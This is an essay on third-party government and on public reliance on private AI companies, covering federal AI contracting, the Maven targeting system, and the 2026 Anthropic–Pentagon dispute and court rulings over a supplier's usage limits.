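# Third-party government and public reliance on private AI companies

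## What is third-party government, and why can the government that pays lose control?

Third-party government is the delivery of public programmes through bodies outside the government that pays for them, where those bodies also decide a good part of how the programmes work. They may be companies, charities, banks, universities, hospitals or lower levels of government, and artificial intelligence companies are among the newest. Lester Salamon, an American political scientist, introduced the term in a *Washington Post* article in June 1980 and developed the idea a year later in the journal *Public Policy*. He wanted to explain why the federal workforce had not kept pace with the large growth of American government over the twentieth century. His explanation was that the federal government had taken on new purposes by raising the money and setting the aims, while relying on others to do the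 work instead of hiring more staff.

Critics and defenders of the arrangement have argued ever since about accountability and capacity. Accountability means that the public, a legislature or a court can find out who made a decision, demand reasons and change it. Capacity is the staff, knowledge and equipment a government needs to specify work, check it, replace whoever does it, or do it itself.

### What makes a third party more than a supplier

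Governments have always bought things, and American contracting goes back to the Revolutionary War. Salamon (2001), in *The New Governance and the Tools of Public Action*, argued that the new element was shared discretion. Discretion is the freedom to decide how to carry out a public task within the limits of the law or contract. A firm that prints tax forms has almost none, and so does an agent who performs a closely defined duty under close supervision, a form of delegation governments have used for generations. But an outside body that decides who gets help, in what form and on what terms is doing some of the governing.

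The line between third-party government and ordinary purchasing is not sharp. Salamon excluded procurement (the process and rules by which a government buys goods and services) when an agency is only buying supplies for its own operations. He also observed in a footnote that a contract for a major weapons system is more "indirect" than one for an off-the-shelf product, because the government has to leave more of the decisions to the contractor. The legal form of a deal is therefore little guide to how much public discretion it hands over. Two purchases can go through the same office under the same rules, and only one of them may give the contractor meaningful discretion.

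Loan guarantees were his standard example. A government that wants more lending to some group of borrowers could lend the money itself. Under a guarantee, a commercial bank makes the loan, and the government promises to repay the bank if the borrower defaults. The bank's lending officers then run the programme, in the sense that they decide on the applications. They apply a banker's priorities and criteria, so the programme is likely to differ from the one a public lender would have run, even if nobody breaks a rule.

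Public mental health care in Tucson, Arizona, was a more extreme case. Several federal and state programmes funded it, but no federal or state official ever met the patients or the people who treated them. The state had a "master contract" with a private nonprofit called ADAPT, Inc., which in turn contracted with more than twenty local agencies that delivered the services. An official in the state capital who wanted to know why a patient had been turned away would have had to ask ADAPT, which would have had to ask the agency. Salamon conceded that Tucson might be an extreme case, but he thought the pattern had been central to American government for a generation.

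### How much of government works this way

Salamon's best evidence is local. In sixteen American communities in 1982, private bodies delivered about 60% of government-funded human services (42% by nonprofits and 19% by for-profit firms), and public agencies delivered the other 39%. These shares are rounded and weighted by each community's spending. Public agencies delivered 88% of housing and community development but only a third of health services. Salamon also used the date to criticize later reformers, who proposed to shake up government by bringing in private providers when this had already happened.

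By Salamon's count, "indirect" tools made up 72% of the US federal government's activity in fiscal year 1999, or about $2.6 trillion out of $3.6 trillion. He called the total a rough estimate, and it needs careful interpretation because it combines amounts that aren't directly comparable. It includes $199 billion of contracts, which is money spent; $252 billion of loan guarantees, most of which the government will pay only if borrowers default; $602 billion of tax expenditures, which is revenue the government chose not to collect because of special tax breaks; and $200 billion for regulation, which never passes through the Treasury.

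If we count only actual budget outlays, the total in his table falls to $1,703 billion. Contracts, grants and vouchers account for $736 billion of that, or 43%, well below 72%. But a large part of the remaining outlays is interest on the debt and income support, where the government mostly sends money to people. Excluding those, federal employees directly provided $187 billion of goods and services, about a fifth of the total, compared with $736 billion through the three indirect tools. The claim of heavy reliance therefore holds under a stricter definition, but it would be wrong to read the 72% as a share of federal spending.

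This pattern also exists outside the United States. In the Netherlands, a long conflict between secular and religious communities over schooling ended in the early twentieth century with a compromise in which the state funded private schools, many of them religious. German law requires the state to turn to independent welfare associations before setting up its own services.

Governments keep choosing third-party government partly because it is efficient. Outside bodies have skills and buildings that an agency lacks, they can compete with one another, and a government can try something without first creating a bureaucracy for it. Salamon gave at least as much weight to politics. In the 1930s American banks opposed federal home lending, and the government overcame their opposition with guarantees, which left the lending to them. In the 1960s Medicare, the federal health insurance programme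 for older people, paid existing hospitals based on their costs, which softened the medical profession's resistance. A legislature can often pass a programme only by giving the affected interests a share in running it. The tools that pass most easily therefore tend to be the hardest to manage afterwards, which Salamon called the paradox of third-party government.

### Five tools, and the problem of the smart buyer

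Donald Kettl, another American political scientist, treated the same facts as a management problem in *Government by Proxy: (Mis?)Managing Federal Programs* (1988). He took the word "proxy" from an earlier textbook by Harold Seidman and Robert Gilmour. Kettl examined five very different instruments: contracts, grants, loans, tax expenditures and regulation. The material Salamon later gathered on each of them shows where the government loses control.

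With a contract, the government relies on competition to keep the supplier honest, but there is often little competition. Few firms make military aircraft, for example, and hardly anyone else buys them. The result the government wants can also be hard to define in enforceable terms, as when a contractor must get the most disadvantaged welfare recipients into permanent jobs. Grants raise a different problem because the recipient is often a state or local government with its own voters and legal powers. Salamon compared a federal grant to a "hunting license" that entitles Washington to start bargaining.

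Problems with loans are less visible. Until 1990 the US budget recorded a guaranteed loan only when the borrower was expected to default, so a legislature could commit very large sums that did not appear in the budget. Tax expenditures were even harder to see, because they had no official record before the 1970s. They can also pay people to do what they would have done anyway. In regulation, the third party is the regulated firm, which knows its own plant better than any inspector does. The economist Charles Schultze described the result as a race in which the firm looks for loopholes, the regulator closes them, and the volume of rules keeps growing.

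Kettl's next book on the subject, *Sharing Power* (1994), focused on buying and asked why the "competition prescription", the advice to hand public work to competing private firms, had delivered so much less than its advocates promised. Kettl argued that government seldom buys in truly competitive markets and has often been a poor judge of the markets it does buy in. He wanted it to become a "smart buyer", one that knows what it wants, can choose who should supply it, and can judge what it has received. This standard is more demanding than it sounds, because a government can run an impeccable tender and still be unable to judge what it receives.

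Kettl's argument rests on five case studies: the A-76 programme, under which federal agencies compared the cost of their own staff with that of private firms; FTS-2000, the federal telephone system; Superfund, which cleans up toxic waste sites; the Department of Energy's production of nuclear weapons; and contracting by state and local governments. In general, problems of governance and management grew as the market became less perfect. The market for routine services works fairly well, since many firms offer them and most officials can tell whether the work is done. The market for nuclear weapons is far less perfect, with one customer, very few possible suppliers, and a product whose quality an outsider cannot inspect. Kettl wanted government to manage its contracts far more aggressively rather than do everything itself, and he thought this would take political leadership and a change of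 culture inside the agencies. Five cases cannot establish how strongly these problems depend on the market, but they show why anyone who recommends contracting should have to describe the market for what the government would buy.

### Why the party that pays knows less

Economists have a standard model for this loss of control, in which a principal pays for a task and an agent performs it. Salamon used the model to explain why the agent so often has more control than the principal, even though the principal holds the money.

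No contract can foresee everything, so the principal has to leave the agent some discretion. While doing the work, the agent learns things the principal does not know, such as how hard the job was, which corners it could cut and what a better effort would have achieved. The agent also has its own interests, and may want to save effort, protect its margin or serve the easiest clients first. When a result disappoints, the principal cannot easily tell bad luck from bad work, and the agent knows this. Economists call the resulting danger moral hazard. The principal can reduce it by finding out more, through audits, inspections, tests or expert staff of its own, but all of these cost money, and at some point further checking costs more than it saves.

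Suppose a government has awarded a large contract and must decide how much monitoring is worth paying for. It can spend nothing, $2 million or $4 million, and it loses money to any waste and poor work it fails to catch.

| Spending on monitoring | Remaining loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| $2 million | $5 million | $7 million |
| $4 million | $4 million | $8 million |

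The first $2 million of monitoring saves $5 million, but the next $2 million saves only $1 million. So the buyer should stop at $2 million and accept the remaining $5 million loss, even though more monitoring would reduce it. In general, the buyer should spend more on monitoring as long as each extra dollar prevents more than a dollar of loss. A newspaper that discovers the $5 million loss will call it a scandal, but the official responsible may have done nothing wrong.

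Suppose instead that the buyer's staff do not understand the work very well, so that $2 million of monitoring reduces the loss only to $9 million, and $4 million reduces it only to $8 million. The totals become $10 million with no monitoring, $11 million and $12 million. The cheapest option is now to accept the whole loss and not monitor at all. The example connects to Kettl's smart buyer because expertise makes monitoring worth paying for. A government without that expertise may look negligent when it knows too little for monitoring to save more than it costs. The example also understates the buyer's difficulty, because it assumes that the buyer knows the figures in the second column. A real buyer that has not been monitoring does not know how much it is losing.

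According to Salamon, control also becomes more expensive as the aims of principal and agent diverge, because the principal needs more information to be equally sure of the agent's work. He reported that public managers of human services have traditionally preferred nonprofit contractors to for-profit ones because they expected nonprofits to share roughly the government's aims.

Shared aims do not remove the difficulty. To explain why, Salamon drew on network theory, which studies policy-making among organisations that depend on one another. These organisations differ in kind, may have little experience of working together, and each see the task from their own position. Some depend on the others more than others do, and their relationships shift during the work. Two parties can want the same outcome but with different urgency or in a different order. Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky had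 reached a similar conclusion in *Implementation* (1973), their study of a federal programme in Oakland that was delayed simply by the need to get agreement at every stage.

In another invented example, twenty agencies all support a programme, and each must approve a step by a certain date. Each has a 95% chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that all twenty approve in time is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. The programme will probably be late even though no agency has shirked. Better auditing would not help, because there is no misconduct to find.

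### The dispute over contracting out

Some people do not see the loss of government control as a problem. In *Privatization: The Key to Better Government* (1987), E. S. Savas argued for moving public work into private hands because government agencies serve the public badly. As Salamon set out the case, civil service protections shield officials from the citizens they are supposed to serve as well as from politicians, which leaves them free to pursue their own interests. A company has to pay attention to its customers because it can lose them. The principal-agent model supports this argument up to a point, since public employees are agents too and can shirk. But the argument only works if customers can judge the service and switch to another supplier. Where there is one supplier, or where the buyer cannot tell good work from bad, the company does not risk losing customers by doing bad work,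 and the public has replaced one unresponsive provider with another.

Ronald Moe, by contrast, insisted on a sharp line between public and private in "Exploring the Limits of Privatization" (1987). He argued that government acts for the whole people and alone may lawfully use force, and that it must not delegate or share the functions that embody this sovereignty. He allowed national security and public safety as secondary reasons for keeping a function in public hands. A better contract would not answer his objection, because a contractor can decide competently without having the right to decide. The weakness of his argument is that the line is hard to draw. If the discretion of a bank's lending officer counts as public authority, then since the 1930s much of American government has delegated functions that Moe said it must keep.

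Critics of the "hollow state" worry about a slower loss of control. The phrase, which H. Brinton Milward and Keith Provan did much to establish, describes a government that funds and answers for services but has largely lost the ability to provide them. (Salamon took his account of Tucson from their research.) An agency that ran clinics last year knows what a clinic costs and what can go wrong in one. After twenty years of contracts, the people who knew have retired, and the agency can no longer judge its suppliers with confidence or take the work back. In the invented example, it has moved from the first set of figures to the second. The damage is hard to see until the contractors perform badly, and by then it is expensive to repair.

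Salamon accepted most of these difficulties but still defended the arrangement. He argued that the state is good at raising money and setting broad directions, while nonprofits are good at delivering services on a human scale and trying new things. He saw similar gains from working with business. But he thought the arrangement had to be managed well, and he quoted Kettl's warning that government's relationships with the private sector "are not self-administering" and require a strong, competent government. Officials who can no longer give orders have to learn to find partners, keep them working together, and offer enough reward to get the work done without handing out windfalls, which takes more skill than running an agency. Salamon also admitted that his claims about which tools lead to which results were plausible hypotheses rather than proven facts.

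Salamon conceded most on accountability. American administrative law tries to make agencies exercise their discretion openly, for instance by requiring them to publish proposed rules and take comments on them. Those procedures don't cover discretion that has moved to a third party. Salamon answered that the third parties check one another and bargain until they reach something all of them can accept, and that classical ideas of democratic accountability "may need to be loosened". He could point to a study of federal grants in which detailed guidelines from Washington at first provoked resistance, but the two sides came to cooperate once professionals held the key posts at both levels of government. But both sides in that study were governments that answer to voters. When an agency bargains with a contractor, a citizen who has no part in the bargaining gains little from an outcome that satisfies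 the two of them.

The later defence rests on an even more favourable case, cooperation with nonprofits. Salamon and Toepler (2015), in *Government–Nonprofit Cooperation*, argued that this cooperation is natural and necessary because each side makes up for limits in the other, and that nonprofits should help to design programmes as well as deliver them. They noted that by the late 1980s American nonprofits received about four times as much from government as from private charity. Nonprofits may not distribute profits to owners, and many were already working in a field before the government entered it. Neither is true of a profit-seeking company with few competitors and a product that its customer does not fully understand. A government may still be right to hire such a company, but by Salamon's own account of principals and agents, this kind of partner is the most expensive to control.

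## How far do governments now rely on private AI companies, and what is new about it?

Governments get AI from several kinds of company, including frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, and firms that sell agencies products built on those models. A government can therefore come to rely on a frontier company with which it has no contract. No public record tracks these links. The best figures come from the United States, and they count contracts, uses and users, which only roughly indicate how much an agency would struggle if it lost a supplier.

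### Public services

*Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, a Brookings Institution study (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), found 1,743 new US federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their descriptions. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion under these contracts, up from $675 million in the previous batch of contracts. The new contracts could eventually be worth $91.8 billion, and the Defense Department accounted for 98.9% of that potential value.

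Spending is clearly rising, but it is hard to say how fast. The $91.8 billion is the most agencies could spend under the contracts, and they had committed less than 8% of it. The two batches of contracts also cover different periods, about thirty months for the new one and about twenty for the previous one. Some of the counts are inconsistent. The study lists 657 Defense Department contracts in 2024 but only 489 contracts in its whole sample for that year, perhaps because one of the figures is cumulative. A search for "AI" also misses AI that is bundled with other software, and it includes contracts in which AI is a small part of the work.

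Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) draws on the inventories in which federal agencies list their uses of AI. In 2025, 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses, five times as many as in 2023. Many are routine office tasks, but 170 of the Justice Department's uses support law enforcement. Agencies classed 445 uses as "high-impact", meaning roughly that an important decision is based mainly on the AI's output. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some required information about how the agency was controlling the risks.

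Comparing the two studies gives an idea of how much the keyword search misses. The search found AI contracts at only 28 agencies, including the Defense Department, which does not have to file an inventory. If both studies count agencies the same way, at least fourteen agencies reported using AI without a contract that the search could find. Some of them may have built their own tools.

The inventories have gaps too. Agencies compile their own, some listed ordinary statistical software as AI, and they can leave out national security and research uses. Fewer than half of the entries include information on who developed the tool. Among those that do, contractors were involved in developing 72% of the uses in full operation, compared with about half of those not yet deployed. Brookings suggested that newer projects may rely more on government staff, or that agencies may be able to build a prototype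 but need a company to make it work at scale. The first explanation would mean that government capacity is growing, but one year's figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. A "contractor" also isn't necessarily a frontier AI company. It might be a consultancy, and a tool that an agency's own staff built might still run on a rented model.

### Defence

In July 2025 the Defense Department chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to help it use AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, in national security work. Each contract was worth up to $200 million, as Albon reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025).

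The group has changed since then. On 1 May 2026, the department, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks (DefenseScoop, 2026). Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Anthropic is missing, after a dispute over limits on the use of its models. The announcement calls all eight "frontier" companies, but several are better known for chips or cloud computing, so the Pentagon has fewer than eight independent sources of the best models.

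Most defence staff use these models through GenAI.mil, a portal that opened in December 2025 and now offers Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. James Mazol, a senior research official, said in September 2026 that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, about half a million of them nearly every day (Harper, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, 2026). That same week, the Pentagon's top AI officer said it had more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026). The two figures cannot both be right. Mazol said only about 80,000 people had used generative AI before the portal, on "homebrew, bespoke models" from the Air Force's research laboratory and elsewhere. The department has therefore moved from its own small models to stronger rented ones. Most of this is office work, though,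 and people could go back to doing it the old way.

The US military would find it much harder to stop using the Maven Smart System, its platform for intelligence, targeting and command. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the system's layers. The first is data feeds, which came from 179 sources in US Central Command's version in 2024. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone images and draw boxes around possible targets. Palantir, a data analytics company, supplies the platform that puts all this on one map, where an officer can compare the aircraft or weapons available for a strike, order the strike and watch the result. Another Palantir layer, its Artificial Intelligence Platform, connects the system to a large language model, initially Anthropic's Claude, which answers questions in plain English and looks for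 patterns across thousands of detections.

Taxpayers funded Maven's development, but Palantir owns the platform and the military pays for a licence, Toh and Mullins wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (2026). In Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, argued for licensing because it leaves the burden of development with the supplier. He also said that Maven had already replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

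Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and more than 100,000 by September 2026 (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered that it become a programme of record, a formal acquisition programme with its own place in the budget. The Marine Corps expanded its licensing that October (Vincent, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, 2026). In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a team of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. An exercise is easier than a war, but a military that reorganised around the smaller team could not quickly rebuild the larger one if it lost Maven.

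The model inside Maven is easier to change than the platform around it. In October 2026 Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Later that month Toh and Mullins still thought it unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate substitute, although the reports they cited on the difficulty of removing Claude were from March. Palantir benefits if its customers believe models are easy to swap. But if Sankar is right, the Pentagon depends more on Palantir than on any one model.

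### Expertise

Governments also rely on AI companies for people who understand AI. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Reserve to advise it part-time. They were Sankar, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief.

Governments have brought in engineers from technology companies before. *The political economy of digital government* (Margetts and Dunleavy, 2024) describes how the website for President Obama's health insurance law crashed within hours of its launch in 2013. The White House called in Silicon Valley engineers, including Mikey Dickerson of Google, who later headed the new US Digital Service. But Dickerson left Google to do this work, whereas the Army's new officers could keep their company jobs. Sankar can advise the Army on technology while working for the company that licenses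 Maven to it. Advisers who keep their company jobs have up-to-date knowledge, but they also have a conflict of interest.

The federal government could rely less on private AI companies by hiring more specialists, but Brookings found only 160 listings for full-time federal jobs that explicitly required AI expertise from the start of 2025 to March 2026. The workforce cuts of early 2025 may also have removed many recent AI hires, because staff on probation were the easiest to dismiss.

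The British government has partnerships with Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and Palantir. *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a paper for the campaigning Open Rights Group, describes these as an exchange in which the companies invest in the country and public bodies use their technology. If this description is fair, ministers have a reason to be lenient with suppliers whose investment they want. The paper also cites a figure, from a November 2025 tracker, of more than 1,500 public-sector AI contracts worth a reported £3.35 billion.

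### How AI differs from earlier contracting

Margetts and Dunleavy, who interviewed more than 45 officials and technology leaders in the United States, Britain and Australia, traced two earlier waves of reliance. From the 1980s governments handed their computing to systems integrators, large firms that built and ran custom systems under long contracts. Britain's tax authority signed one in 2004 that accounted for 84% of its technology spending. Many agencies lost so much expertise that they could no longer act as an "intelligent customer", a British phrase close to Kettl's smart buyer. In the 2010s governments turned to cloud computing, renting storage and processing from companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Agencies regained some expertise, because a cloud customer has to know which services to order and how they fit together. So buying from a private company does not always reduce a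 government's expertise, and anyone who claims that AI is different has to compare it with the cloud as well as with older contracts.

Before AI, governments were already renting technology that the supplier kept updating. A cloud storage upgrade leaves a customer's files unchanged, but an update to an AI model may change its answers to the same questions, and nobody can list in advance which answers will change. American security approvals for cloud services rely heavily on a one-time assessment, so officials can end up using something other than what they approved. A contract can keep a model fixed for a while, but the agency then misses improvements that other customers get.

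Governments have also used systems whose inner workings they could not see. Fujitsu supplied the British Post Office with an accounting system called Horizon, whose errors made it look as if local postmasters were stealing. About 900 faced prosecution, and Fujitsu later admitted withholding evidence of errors it had known about since 1999. In principal-agent terms, Fujitsu was an agent that knew more than its principal, the Post Office. A court could have learned the truth about Horizon by making Fujitsu open its files, but an AI company may not know why its model flagged someone for investigation, and its files may contain no explanation.

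Several vendors' products can run on the same model. Long chains of suppliers already existed in Salamon's Tucson case, and many firms' software also shares cloud services. But a cloud failure is usually obvious, while a model's mistake can look like any other answer. Suppose an agency checks one vendor's fraud detector against another's, and each misses 10% of fraudulent claims. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of fraudulent claims get past both. If both vendors rent the same model and all the mistakes come from it, the second detector catches nothing the first missed, and the full 10% get through.

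The biggest difference is that governments buy these models for general reasoning, so buying one does not determine how it will be used. The Pentagon did not specify any missions when it announced the July 2025 contracts. Maven first linked intelligence and operations, and is now spreading into logistics and budgeting. Spreadsheets are general tools too, but nobody thinks their makers share in governing, because a spreadsheet applies a formula that an official chose. A model can supply part of the judgement, such as which applicant looks suspicious or which strike option should come first. That judgement is the discretion at the centre of Salamon's definition of third-party government. In his examples, a legislature or an agency handed over discretion deliberately, through a loan guarantee or a master contract. With a general model, an official can hand some of it over by typing a question,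 and the contract will not show it.

The official can reject the AI's answer, and it is hard to say when advice becomes a decision. Two agencies in the Department of Homeland Security classify similar tools differently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement classed its tools as not high-impact if their output was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Customs and Border Protection classed similar tools as high-impact even though no decision was based on them alone.

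The state may also be a minor customer. Defence already had few suppliers because, as Toh and Mullins recalled, the industry shrank to a handful of dominant firms after the Cold War. But those firms need the Pentagon because they have few other customers, while an AI company can sell the same model to businesses and the public. Anthropic put a contract worth up to $200 million at risk when it refused to loosen its limits for the Pentagon. A supplier that can afford to lose a contract has less to fear when the buyer makes the usual threat to go elsewhere.

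The big cloud companies were already in that position, and Margetts and Dunleavy called government computer systems "minnows" beside Silicon Valley's. But a government has powers that other customers lack. When the Pentagon had a dispute with Anthropic, it also told its other vendors to remove Claude from products they used in Pentagon work.

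## Who decides how a government may use an AI model it has bought?

A buyer normally decides how to use what it has bought, within the law. But AI companies sell access to their models under usage policies, which list things the customer agrees not to do. In 2026, two federal courts reached opposite results in a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over two such restrictions.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

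American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic built special versions for national security work and relaxed its usage policy for them, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations. Anthropic still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks targets and attacks them without a person approving each strike. These limits caused no trouble at first, and while they were in force the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and then its July 2025 contract.

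In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude, Anthropic's AI model, on the GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon wanted an any-lawful-use term, which lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, even if the supplier's own limits forbid it. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to put an any-lawful-use term in every contract for AI services.

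Hegseth met Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. It is hard to see how both threats could be justified, since the first implies that the company is a danger to military systems and the second implies that it is essential to them.

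Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave some up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced on X that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March his under secretary, Emil Michael, was still emailing Amodei about contract language, and wrote that "we are very close here".

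### Why two courts disagreed

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two separate statutes, and challenges to them go to different courts. Anthropic sued in both on 9 March.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | sabotage a system, maliciously add functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
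| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Set aside, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

The California judge, Rita Lin, found little evidence behind the designation. Michael's four-page memo justifying it had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But Anthropic showed that it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because the company had criticised the government in the press. Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, had denied it a fair hearing beforehand, and had no statutory power to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with it.

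The government had already retreated from Hegseth's claim, made in a post, that contractors could not use Claude even for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that government lawyers told the court that contractors could.

The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) applied a broader statute and took a broader view of the risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude that prevent the model from performing tasks", and that these restrictions had stopped government users more than once. A recent dispute over an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon uncertain whether Claude "would perform as needed and intended".

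The majority held that this could amount to "manipulating" the product, even without a bad motive. The test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news report on the ruling. The majority also rejected the argument that Anthropic cannot alter a deployed model, because the Pentagon will need newer versions and Anthropic trains each of them.

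Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that it meant deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. In her reading, a contractor that openly states and enforces its restrictions is not manipulating anything. Henderson warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label.

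Congress wrote "any person" in the 2018 statute where the older one has "an adversary", so the majority had good reason to think the newer law covers more people. It is less clear that it also covers more kinds of conduct, because "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list made up mostly of hostile acts. Under the majority's reading, a secretary could find this kind of risk in any leading AI company, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. The statute does require the secretary to decide that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but the majority accepted a "clean break" with Anthropic in place of a slower inquiry into each use of Claude.

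The evidence of past refusals is also weaker than the majority's summary suggests. The best-documented case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the California court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

The two courts disagreed partly because they were applying different statutes and partly because they reached different conclusions about why the government had acted. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. Both motives could have been present. In his memo, Michael complained about both the company's terms of service and its "increasingly hostile manner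 through the press".

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to different threats. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree to. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive, which is suggestive but a small sample. The second designation stands in the meantime, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems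 despite the California ruling.

Neither court had to decide who ought to set the limits on a government's use of AI. The dispute has produced three serious answers.

### The case for government control

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended the Pentagon's position on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. Thayer argued that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but should not keep control over lawful military uses of a product the military depends on.

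The argument is partly democratic and partly practical. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a budget, but the public has no vote on who runs Anthropic. Ronald Moe's objection to privatisation applies fully here, because the use of force is the clearest example of a function that belongs to the state. Officers also need to know before an operation that a tool will work during it, without wondering how a supplier's lawyers would read the contract.

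According to Michael's account of the negotiations, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If so, Anthropic would have been deciding case by case whether the military could use tools it had already bought, which goes well beyond declining to sell. Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular operation. The limits were also purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could see little of what the Pentagon was doing, so "veto" is a strong word for the power it had.

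The larger difficulty is that an any-lawful-use term permits whatever the law does not forbid, including things lawmakers never considered. For example, American agencies have bought phone location records from data brokers without a warrant. An AI model could help to follow millions of people through such records, far more than a team of analysts could. Amodei made this point to the Pentagon during the negotiations, writing that existing law "was not written to address" what AI makes possible. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban the weapons. It is also the department's own policy, so a defense secretary can rewrite it.

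The executive branch's own lawyers usually decide what the law allows, often in secret. People who never learn that an agency is watching them cannot take it to court. The democratic argument for leaving the decision to the government is therefore strong where Congress has considered a use and allowed it. Where Congress has not considered the use, a contract term permitting any lawful use mostly transfers the decision from a company to a cabinet secretary.

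The argument also does not justify everything the Pentagon did. A government that cannot get the terms it wants can buy from another supplier, and Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to do so. But a government needs a further reason to stop other companies from using the rejected supplier in their military work.

### The case for letting a supplier refuse

Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. It told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that if used for mass surveillance, it might collect more about Americans than its user intended. In principal-agent terms, Anthropic was an agent volunteering unfavorable information about its own product, which a sensible buyer should want even if it then decides to take the risk.

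The company also had a moral reason to refuse, saying that dropping the two limits would contradict the purpose for which its founders had created it. People do not normally have to sell their work for a purpose they think is wrong, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The refusal also served the public by drawing attention to gaps in the law that few people had been discussing. The D.C. Circuit's ruling may make such public refusals rarer, as Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors could become more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon.

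A company's refusal limits a government more when fewer other companies could do the work. A sole supplier's refusal can restrict the government almost as a law would, while a government with several capable suppliers can usually turn to another. Suppose each capable supplier has a 50% chance of refusing a particular use, independently of the others. With one supplier, the government has a 50% chance of being unable to get what it wants. With five, that chance falls to about 3% (0.5 to the power of 5).

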